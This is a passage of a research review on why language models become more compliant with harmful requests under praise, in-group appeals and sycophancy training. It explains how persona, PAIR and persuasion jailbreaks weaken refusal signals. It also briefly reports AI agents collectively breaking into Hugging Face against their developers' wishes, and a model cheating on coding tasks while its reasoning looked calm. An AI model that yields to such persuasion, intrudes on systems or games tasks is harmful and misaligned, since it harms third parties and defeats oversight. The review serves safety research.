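GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all split the points almost evenly in the ordinary games, but Astra and Sonnet clearly favoured their own group after a scripted history in which groups had favoured themselves. Their even splits in the ordinary games had created an even history, which they then followed, so those games alone did not reveal this favouritism. Opus was more resistant to favouring its own group, although it still copied favouritism towards outsiders.

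A person's past behaviour could also outweigh group membership. When the outsider had been generous to the agent and the member of its own group had been stingy, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider. The four smallest still favoured their own group.

Each figure in the table comes from only eight societies, and some of Chen's other comparisons used as few as four. The agents in a society share a history, so eight societies provide eight independent results, not 64. That is enough to detect the large reversals, but small differences between models may be due to chance. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero, although the effect persisted under every wording in nine stronger models.

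### Would the same effects appear in refusals?

These experiments make it plausible that an in-group appeal could affect refusals, but they can't be used to estimate by how much. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests. They probably do much less to train models to share points evenly between Blue and Gold, so a group label has less training to overcome in the game.

An appeal to shared identity also differs from the conformity experiment, in which seven group members gave the model an answer to copy. Someone who merely claims to be a fellow AI hasn't shown the model what a harmful answer looks like. The attacker would also have to supply an example, and then, as with the Wharton commitment results, the model might just be continuing the pattern.

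Chen's results suggest that examples of the group's behaviour could matter more than the claim of membership. In Meincke and Shapiro's tests, citing a survey of AIs had no effect, which suggests otherwise. But a reported survey is much weaker evidence than a detailed log of what the group has done.

Soffer and colleagues also cite a real case in which AI agents acted together against their developers' wishes. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", and there was strong pressure to follow the group's norms. The incident shows that such language can accompany harmful behaviour, but not that it caused it. The agents were also working on a shared task and exchanging information, which could have led them to cooperate without a sense of shared identity.

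A claim to be an AI can also change what a request means. Many systems now have agents pass work to one another, so a model might reasonably treat a message from another agent as part of an authorised task. Higher compliance could therefore come from mistaking the request for an authorised one rather than from favouring AIs. Comparing requests from an agent in the model's own family with requests from an agent in a different family, both with the same stated role, would largely avoid this problem.

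## Why would a model respond to social cues at all?

No one has established why praise or a family tie changes how often a language model refuses. There are three main explanations, and more than one could be right. The model may be imitating human text, in which people often agree after a compliment. It may be treating some cues as evidence that a request is legitimate. Or its refusal training may have covered so few phrasings that many changes in wording, social or not, weaken a refusal. Researchers have begun to study how the network produces refusals, which helps in choosing between these explanations.

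Suppose a harmful request stays the same and only the text around it changes. The explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Praise | A claimed professional purpose | Odd wording with no social cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | More compliance | More compliance | No consistent effect |
| Evidence about intent | Almost no effect | More compliance | Almost no effect |
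| Narrow refusal training | No more effect than other unfamiliar wording | No more effect than other unfamiliar wording | Often more compliance |

### Imitation of human text

Meincke and colleagues call language models "parahuman", meaning that they act much as people do despite having no human biology or lived experience. Their account starts from next-word prediction. Human writing contains many passages in which someone pays a compliment, asks for a favour and gets it. A network trained on enough of them will learn that

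$$P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{praise, request}) > P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{request}).$$

A model could respond to social cues without any wish to be liked, because in the text it learns from, those cues tend to come before compliance. This reasoning gives a prediction for each of Cialdini's principles. Titles and credentials, for example, tend to come before deference, and a phrase like "as fellow Americans" tends to come before a request that the audience grants. Meincke and colleagues suggest that preference training then strengthens these patterns, though they present this as the most plausible account, not an established one.

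The weak point is that they didn't measure how often praise precedes agreement in training text, and only suggest that it is likely to be common. Human writing also contains many people who use flattery to deceive others or get something from them, so if praise had lowered compliance, the same account could have explained it as learned wariness of flatterers. Researchers could test this account by counting how often agreement follows praise in an open training dataset, or by checking whether praise makes an agreeing reply more likely in a model that has had no instruction or preference training.

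There is better evidence that models inherit other human patterns from text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters experiencing 171 different emotions to identify a pattern of activity inside the model for each emotion. These patterns came largely from the model's original training on text, although later training changed how strongly they appeared. Artificially strengthening the pattern for a pleasant emotion while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. A compliment could conceivably work in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test whether praise makes a model less likely to refuse a request.

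Emotional language doesn't always make a model more compliant. *EmoRSS* (2026) addresses cases where emotional wording leads models to refuse harmless requests. These refusals are compatible with the idea that models imitate people, since people often respond to distress with caution or concern.

### How humanlike are the effects?

If models are imitating people, their responses should resemble human ones in size as well as direction, but the resemblance is fairly loose. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in their 2025 study were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. Soffer and colleagues, however, found much weaker in-group conformity in models than in the human experiment they used for comparison.

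The "ten times" figure may exaggerate how unusual models are. Classic compliance experiments also found large effects. Accepting a small road-safety sign raised homeowners' agreement to a large one by about 59 points, compared with 36 points for commitment in the 2026 Wharton study. These experiments are famous partly because their effects were large, so they aren't typical either. The stakes also differ, because a homeowner has to live with the sign and a chat model faces no comparable consequence.

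Effect sizes are poor evidence for or against imitation, because refusal training can shrink an effect that the model learned from text, and stories may over-represent successful persuasion. A consistent ranking of the persuasion principles would be more convincing, but the order changed between the two Wharton studies and between the six models that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested. Jordan also found that the door-in-the-face technique helped with some models and backfired with others.

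"Parahuman" therefore reasonably describes the direction of most effects, but so far it hasn't helped much to predict which tactic will work on which model, or how well.

### Cues as evidence about intent

Some social cues give a model a good reason to change its answer. A question about dangerous drug interactions might come from a nurse or from someone planning to hurt a relative. The model can't check who is asking, but the user's stated purpose is still some evidence.

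Suppose that 10% of people who ask a particular question intend to misuse the answer. Suppose also that 30% of the harmless users mention a clinical job, while 10% of the harmful ones falsely claim to have one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of misuse given the claim is

$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.30} \approx 3.6\%.$$

Whether this should change the answer depends on the stakes. If a misused answer does 19 times as much harm as a well-used answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of misuse is below 5%. In this case, the model should answer only if the user makes the claim. Answering then is reasonable rather than gullible, even though some of the users who make the claim are lying.

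The calculation changes once attackers learn that the claim works. If 60% of harmful users make it, the chance of misuse given the claim rises to about 18%, higher than for a user who doesn't mention a job. A model that learned to trust the claim when mostly honest users made it would then be easy to exploit.

What matters is how much more common a cue is among one group than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{misuse})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{misuse})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

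If 20% of harmful users and 20% of harmless users praise the model, the chance of misuse stays at 10% when a user praises it. If the figure for harmful users is 25%, because some of them are trying to manipulate the model, and the figure for harmless users is still 20%, the chance rises to about 12%. Praise therefore gives the model almost no reason to help, and possibly a small reason to be careful.

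Praise is a cleaner test of social influence than authority or a professional claim. When a claimed job raises compliance, the model may be responding sensibly to evidence about the user. That explanation is much harder to defend for the 7-point effect of praise in the 2026 Wharton study. It remains possible, because the user praised the model's clear explanations of chemistry, and someone who values clear explanations might seem slightly more likely to be a real student.

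Evidence alone also does not explain the family result well. A famous scientist has a more obvious legitimate reason to ask about chemistry than a student's sister does, yet Meincke and colleagues found higher compliance with the sister. But their social proof control, which mentioned university courses, had high compliance, as one would expect if models treat an academic setting as evidence of a harmless purpose.

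### Narrow refusal training

In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns to understand far more kinds of text than its refusal training covers, so it may refuse a plain request but answer the same request in a form that was rare in that training. The second, competing objectives, is that training a model to be helpful and follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse.

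Strong evidence shows that wording affects compliance even without a social cue. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma 4 31B answered 52.6% of 647 harmful requests when they were worded indirectly and 1.9% when they were worded bluntly. Compliance varied even more between the 2025 Wharton controls.

However, unfamiliar wording doesn't always weaken refusals. Extra context seems to have lowered compliance in the 2026 liking control, as a harmless earlier question did in Jordan's experiment. Developers now train on many known jailbreaks, so a contrived scene may make a model more likely to refuse.

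Mismatched generalisation also doesn't easily explain why praise beats a control that is just as unfamiliar. One possibility is luck. If small changes in wording have large, arbitrary effects, a single pair of prompts could easily differ by 7 points for reasons unrelated to praise. But then the control should win about half the time. In the 2026 study, all seven principles had higher average compliance with the treatment prompts. If each had an even chance of going either way, the probability of that would be

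$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{128} \approx 0.8\%.$$

This is decent evidence that the social content matters in general, but not for every principle. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the figure because the researchers revised some cues after seeing how models responded to earlier versions, which could have favoured the treatment prompts.

Competing objectives can explain an effect of praise more directly. Praise or disappointment makes pleasing the user part of the exchange, while a plain request gives little indication of what would please them. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three models on sycophantic answers, then sent them harmful requests accompanied by praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The models' refusal rates were 7.8 to 27.7 points lower than before this training.

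That result fits the idea that eagerness to please competes with refusal. But the added text also urged the models to comply, so the result can't be attributed to the social cue alone. Wang and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the models had recognised the requests as harmful, so it remains a hypothesis that models recognise harm and answer anyway to please the user.

### The refusal direction

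Testing that hypothesis requires looking inside the network. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update. A direction is a particular pattern of change across that list. Researchers usually find the refusal direction by averaging the activations for many harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and subtracting:

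$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They can then measure how strongly this pattern is present in a new prompt, using the projection $x \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$, where $x$ is the prompt's activations.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that this pattern affects whether a model refuses. Removing it stopped a range of open chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers warned that its meaning was unclear. It might represent refusal, or something like harm or danger.

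*Minionese* (2026) describes later research in which Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. A single direction is still a useful approximation, at least for the open models studied.

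### Does persuasion hide the harm or weaken the refusal?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), studied what the direction means by separating two signals. Activations at the end of the user's instruction mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt, after the markers that chat software adds, mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

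To check that the model's harmfulness signal was different from its refusal signal, researchers took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No".

A reader of their LessWrong post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, so this test might undermine the claim that the second signal controls refusal. The researchers replied that the name mainly described what the signal does. In their view, it may prompt the words models use to refuse without representing a decision to decline.

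The distinction gives a way to test how persuasion works. If persuasive wording makes a request look legitimate, the harmfulness signal should fall, but it should stay high if the wording only makes the model less likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that a classifier based on the harmfulness signal still flagged as harmful 75% of the persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter.

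In most of these cases, the attack worked even though information about the harm was still present in the network. This counts against the idea that persuasion succeeds mainly by making requests look harmless, although the attack may have worked that way in the other 25%. The prompts weren't a clean test of praise or shared identity, so the proportion could be quite different for those cues.

Other jailbreaks affect the two signals in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Asking the model to adopt an unrestricted persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, had the reverse effect. With both attacks, the harmfulness signal was strong once the model had begun its answer, but by then it was too late to prevent the harmful response.

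Persuasion attacks might use either route. An in-group appeal set in a role-play somewhat resembles a persona attack, while a persuasive rewrite that supplies a respectable purpose is closer to PAIR. A simple compliment resembles neither, and Chua and colleagues didn't test one.

Results for the same attack can also differ between studies. He, Wang and colleagues found in *JailbreakScope* that PAIR prompts still looked harmful in the final layers of older Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, the component most associated with refusal was about as active as it was for plain harmful requests, but the activity of the component most associated with agreement rose from roughly zero to about 98% of its usual level for harmless requests. The tendencies to refuse and to agree seem to compete, with agreement sometimes winning.

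*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found something similar in Vicuna 13B, where a direction associated with helpfulness pointed opposite to the directions for harmfulness and refusal. This was a preliminary result on one old model. The study also found that one jailbreak succeeded on 96.88% of requests to Qwen 14B, even though it seemed to reduce the harmfulness signal less than other jailbreaks did.

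All of this evidence is limited, as He and colleagues point out, because a classifier may be able to read harmfulness from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information when it answers. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a persuaded model "knew" the request was harmful and chose to help.

The closest mechanistic test of a social cue comes from speech. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured how the tone of spoken requests changed the projection onto the refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio. The projection was +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.31 for panicked speech and −0.24 for a commanding voice, though a different speaker recorded the commanding version. Fast speech also lowered it, to −0.18.

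Speed has no obvious social meaning, so part of the effect may come from speech that is less familiar to the model. The larger shift for panic could come from emotion, or from speech that is even less familiar. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and leave several explanations open. A text version of the experiment that compared praise with a matched control could show whether praise lowers the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or neither.

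### Moving away from the assistant character

Rapport and "fellow AI" appeals may also work by changing the character the model plays. A model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and later training selects one of these, a helpful assistant. If developers train refusals mainly as part of that character, the model could refuse less reliably when a conversation draws out a different one.

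*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested part of this idea on three open models. The researchers had each model play 275 kinds of character, recorded its activations, and found a direction that separated the assistant from the other characters. The models had a very similar direction before assistant training, when it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The assistant therefore seems to be built partly from human roles that the network learned from text.

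In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant persona when users asked coding questions. They moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations, where users disclosed painful feelings, and in conversations that pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Anthropic reports a separate experiment in which researchers gave the models a role to play and then made harmful requests. Models that had stayed near the assistant persona rarely complied, while those that had moved far from it sometimes did.

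These experiments suggest how an intimate conversation, or one about being an AI, could make a refusal less likely. Models drifted in the emotional conversations, and drift was associated with harmful compliance in the role-play prompts, but neither experiment tested whether a warm conversation leads a model to answer a dangerous request. Friendliness by itself may also cause little drift, since a user can be pleasant while asking about code, and coding conversations kept the models in the assistant role.

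### Why does reasoning only partly help?

Reasoning before answering probably makes models harder to persuade. It reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but social cues still raised compliance in the 2026 Wharton study.

Reasoning can help because it lets the model name the tactic, as one model in the Wharton study did with flattery. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes that remark. In human writing, people who notice flattery often become wary, so a model that imitates human writing should be more likely to refuse. A model that treats the flattery as evidence of attempted manipulation should be too.

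The timing of the harmfulness signal may matter too. Chua and colleagues found that it returned only after the model had started to answer. In a reasoning model, it could return during the intermediate steps, while there is still time to refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning disrupts attempts to control refusal by changing one direction. This also suggests that the prompt alone doesn't determine whether a reasoning model will refuse.

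The network that produces the answer also generates the reasoning, from a prompt that already contains the social cue. A compliment can therefore influence which considerations appear in the reasoning, and the reasoning may never mention a subtle cue. Meincke and colleagues infer that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning.

In Anthropic's work on emotions, researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model cheated more often on impossible coding tasks. In some cases, its written reasoning still appeared calm and methodical. The researchers didn't test flattery, but the result means that written reasoning with no mention of a compliment isn't good evidence that the compliment had no effect.

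A model that mentions the compliment in its reasoning may still comply. Detecting the flattery may have caused the sharp fall in compliance that Meincke and Shapiro described, or models may detect it more often when a prompt is clumsy or the request looks especially dangerous. Researchers could separate these explanations by taking reasoning from the same conversation, adding or deleting the sentence that identifies the flattery, and letting the model continue. If adding the sentence increased refusals, detection itself would be protective.

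## Does training that makes models agreeable make them easier to persuade?

Preference training rewards answers that people like, and people often like to be told they are right. If that makes a model sycophantic, it could also make the model easier to talk out of a refusal. Researchers have good evidence that some kinds of training increase sycophancy, but much less on whether a more sycophantic model refuses less often. In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues found that training on sycophantic answers weakened refusals mainly when the harmful request came with social pressure.

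### How preference training can reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether crowdworkers preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 comparisons they had made between pairs of answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. All else being equal, workers were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and also more likely to choose a truthful one. The effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

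Training can amplify a small preference, however. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a parameter $\lambda$ controls how closely the model has to stay to its starting point. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer with probability $p$ when two answers are otherwise equal. Training to the optimum then multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

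With $p = 0.56$ and the common value $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds rise about elevenfold. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy and other qualities that raters reward, and these differences can cancel or reverse the effect.

Sharma and colleagues prepared answers to 266 misconceptions, some agreeing with the user and some correcting them. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, because the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections explained nothing. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher, although the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction too, but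 less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. Two of the three measures of sycophancy fell when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but two measures rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

More recent evidence suggests that raters don't consistently prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claim. They used a model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three human preference datasets, including the Anthropic one.

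| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreeing was right, such as when the user had stated a true fact. The most important exception here is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions and clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, which recruits in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred answers that did not agree with such claims. Whether human feedback rewards flattery seems to depend a lot on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

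Models now do much of the rating, and they can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded validating the user's views, although the researchers hadn't mentioned agreement in their request. They then trained a small Llama model using 20 pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair favouring a value and the other favouring its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% with neutral instructions. The rate was higher for the favoured value in all 20 pairs, but the difference was small, and the team had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference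 was positive for some and negative for others.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to roll it back three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong.

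OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged in a shorter statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

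OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in 14 models. Putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points.

The update had done well in the automated evaluations that informed OpenAI's release decision, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

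This is good evidence that a commercial developer can accidentally make a model more sycophantic. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that changed one reward signal at a time.

OpenAI also gave no refusal rates. Its pre-launch safety tests focus mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and the update presumably passed them, since the company released it. If so, a model can become obviously sycophantic without failing the usual refusal tests. There seems to be no published test of whether flattery worked better on that version than on the previous one.

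### When does sycophancy appear?

The GPT-4o update changed a model that had already been through every stage of training. Two studies from October 2026 looked at earlier stages, using open models whose developers had published checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Both studies distinguish deference, in which a model moves towards an answer the user suggests, from capitulation, in which it abandons an answer already in the conversation when the user objects.

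*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to the released chat models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that a particular option was right.

Every base model already deferred to such claims, and a professor's claim influenced it more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Instruction tuning and preference training changed the size of these effects but almost never their order. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims in each base model and its released descendant, across four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same claim in the pair had more influence on both models. This deference seems to come from the pretraining text, as one would expect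 if models imitate human writing.

Capitulation followed a different pattern. After the model answered correctly, the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept them on the fifth of questions where they were most certain. Every later checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. Released models gave up between 6% and 52% of the answers they were most certain about.

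Preference training didn't always increase capitulation. In the Tülu 3 models, capitulation was highest after instruction tuning and fell with preference training, but in the OLMo 2 models it rose at both stages.

Yao and colleagues also show how a model can become harder to sway without giving the user's claim any less weight. They measure a model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one:

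$$\text{lead} = \ln \frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}.$$

A model's lead is the natural log of the ratio between the probability it gives its own answer and the probability it gives the user's suggested answer, and the push is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, its lead is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A model that gives them 95% and 1% has a lead of about 4.6. The same push of 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's. Later training stages greatly increased the models' leads, so they changed their answers less often when a claim came with the question. Refusals may work the same way, so a compliment could weaken a very firm refusal without changing the compliance rate.

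Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, covered many more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each lineage being one path from pretraining to a released model. Each model read a short account of something the narrator had done. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then measured how likely it was to switch after an opposing opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark. The neutral remark is an important control because models can switch without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B had an average 46% chance of switching after one.

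In most lineages, both behaviours appeared before instruction tuning. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching by 24 points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points after another 2,000 training steps on data that included instructions. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until instruction tuning, which increased it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

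The two studies tested different things, which could explain why they appear to disagree about whether base models capitulate. Yao and colleagues asked models to defend their own correct answers, while Huang and Cai supplied a verdict that the model might never have chosen. A model has less reason to keep an answer it was given. The opposing opinion in Huang and Cai's study also named an alternative answer. When Yao and colleagues did the same in conversation, the Llama 3.1 base model abandoned about half of its correct answers. Base models also differ in their training, since OLMo 3's developers had already introduced instructions before instruction tuning began.

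Neither study supports the view that preference training creates sycophancy in a model that had none, but Huang and Cai found that later training largely determines which questions a model gives way on. In one scenario, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model. Both models come from the same Llama 3.1 base. Developers therefore can't rely on tests of a related model to find the weak points in their own.

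Both studies measured the probabilities that models assigned to short, fixed answers, and neither tested refusals. They help explain where sycophancy comes from, but they don't show whether it also makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Did warmer models refuse less?

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested a kind of training that developers of companion apps might use. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the model's side of real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained two versions of Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

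The warmer models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so the increase in errors came from the warm style, or something that came with it, and not from training on these conversations alone.

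The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Warmth therefore didn't make these models especially vulnerable to admiration, at least on questions of fact.

The warm and original models refused harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates. This is the best evidence that a model can become more sycophantic without becoming less likely to refuse such requests, but it has two limitations.

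First, the training data may have preserved the models' tendency to refuse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report drawing equally on six kinds of conversation, one of which was refusals. The models were therefore trained on warm refusals, although the keyword search that identified refusals was broad and would also have picked up apologies for things a model couldn't do. Still, a developer who trained only on friendly, helpful answers might get a different result.

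Second, Ibrahim and colleagues included emotional and relational statements in their accuracy tests but not in AdvBench. They therefore measured whether models refuse direct requests, but not whether they still refuse under that kind of pressure. A friendly model might refuse a blunt request as reliably as ever and still give in to a user who says they are relying on it.

### Training a model on sycophantic answers

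Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal. They first looked for a pattern associated with sycophancy inside each of three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B). Each model wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. The requests covered seven kinds of conflict between pleasing the user and using independent judgment, such as responding to a bad plan, a false premise or an unfair accusation.

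To compare the answers, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature $j$, they calculated how much stronger it was in the sycophantic answers, averaged over all $N$ pairs:

$$\bar{\Delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s_j(\text{sycophantic}_i) - s_j(\text{independent}_i)\right].$$

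They chose the feature with the largest average difference. To check that it affected behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model answered new requests. In the 2B model, this turned 128 of 146 independent answers into sycophantic ones. Subtracting it was less effective, turning 109 of 190 sycophantic answers into independent ones.

The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. In some runs, they added the sycophancy feature to the model's activations throughout training and removed it afterwards, to make the trained model less sycophantic. The added feature supplies part of the pattern in the training answers, so the model's weights have less of it to learn.

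Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified equation. If $d$ is the amount of the feature supplied, the amount the weights learn changes by

$$-\frac{w}{w+\rho}\,d,$$

where $w$ is how strongly training pushes the model to fit the examples and $\rho$ is how strongly the weights resist change. Suppose $w = 3$ and $\rho = 1$, the examples call for 8 units of sycophancy, and the model starts with none. The weights would normally learn 6 units. If the researchers supply 4, the weights learn only 3, and those 3 are all that remain when the supply stops.

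Real training is more complicated, but moderate doses had the predicted effect. At a dose of 5, the trained 35B-A3B model gave 131 sycophantic answers out of 400, down from 345. Subtracting the feature during training left the models more sycophantic.

### Direct refusal did not follow sycophancy

Wang and colleagues tested these less sycophantic models on 296 clearly harmful requests with no added pressure. The models didn't consistently refuse more, which suggests that sycophancy isn't a major cause of harmful compliance. In the 35B-A3B model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points compared with ordinary sycophancy training, but direct refusal rose by only 1.7 points. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and direct refusal fell by 7.1 points. Making the models more sycophantic didn't consistently reduce direct refusal either.

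The researchers also repeated the training with randomly chosen features. Some of these did at least as well as the sycophancy feature on direct refusal. So even where refusal rose, reduced sycophancy may not have been the reason.

Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of conflict used to find the feature and to measure sycophancy, and they made up 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. The sycophancy measure therefore overlapped a little with harmful compliance, which makes it more surprising that the two did not change together.

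### What happened under pressure?

For the second test, the researchers added one of four fixed endings to each of the same 296 requests. Each ending combined a social cue, such as praise or disappointment, with an instruction to answer directly. The model judging the answers received the original requests without these endings.

The table gives the direct and pressured refusal rates, and its last column is the pressured rate minus the direct rate, in percentage points. The "reduced sycophancy" rows are for selected models that received the feature during training.

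| Model | Training | Direct refusal | Pressured refusal | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2B | None (base model) | 41.9% | 65.2% | +23.3 |
| 2B | Sycophantic answers | 41.9% | 57.4% | +15.5 |
| 2B | Reduced sycophancy | 75.7% | 75.0% | −0.7 |
| 9B | None (base model) | 87.2% | 90.9% | +3.7 |
| 9B | Sycophantic answers | 78.4% | 65.5% | −12.8 |
| 9B | Reduced sycophancy | 76.7% | 80.1% | +3.4 |
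| 35B-A3B | None (base model) | 88.9% | 91.9% | +3.0 |
| 35B-A3B | Sycophantic answers | 80.4% | 64.2% | −16.2 |
| 35B-A3B | Reduced sycophancy | 85.8% | 90.5% | +4.7 |

Before the sycophancy training, all three base models refused more often with the pressure than without it. Insisting on a direct answer may signal to a model that it should refuse the request.

Training on sycophantic answers lowered the refusal rate under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B-A3B. The two larger models' refusal rates on direct requests also fell by more than 8 points, so about a third of their drop under pressure was unrelated to the pressure itself. The rest occurred because the added text now made them less likely to refuse.

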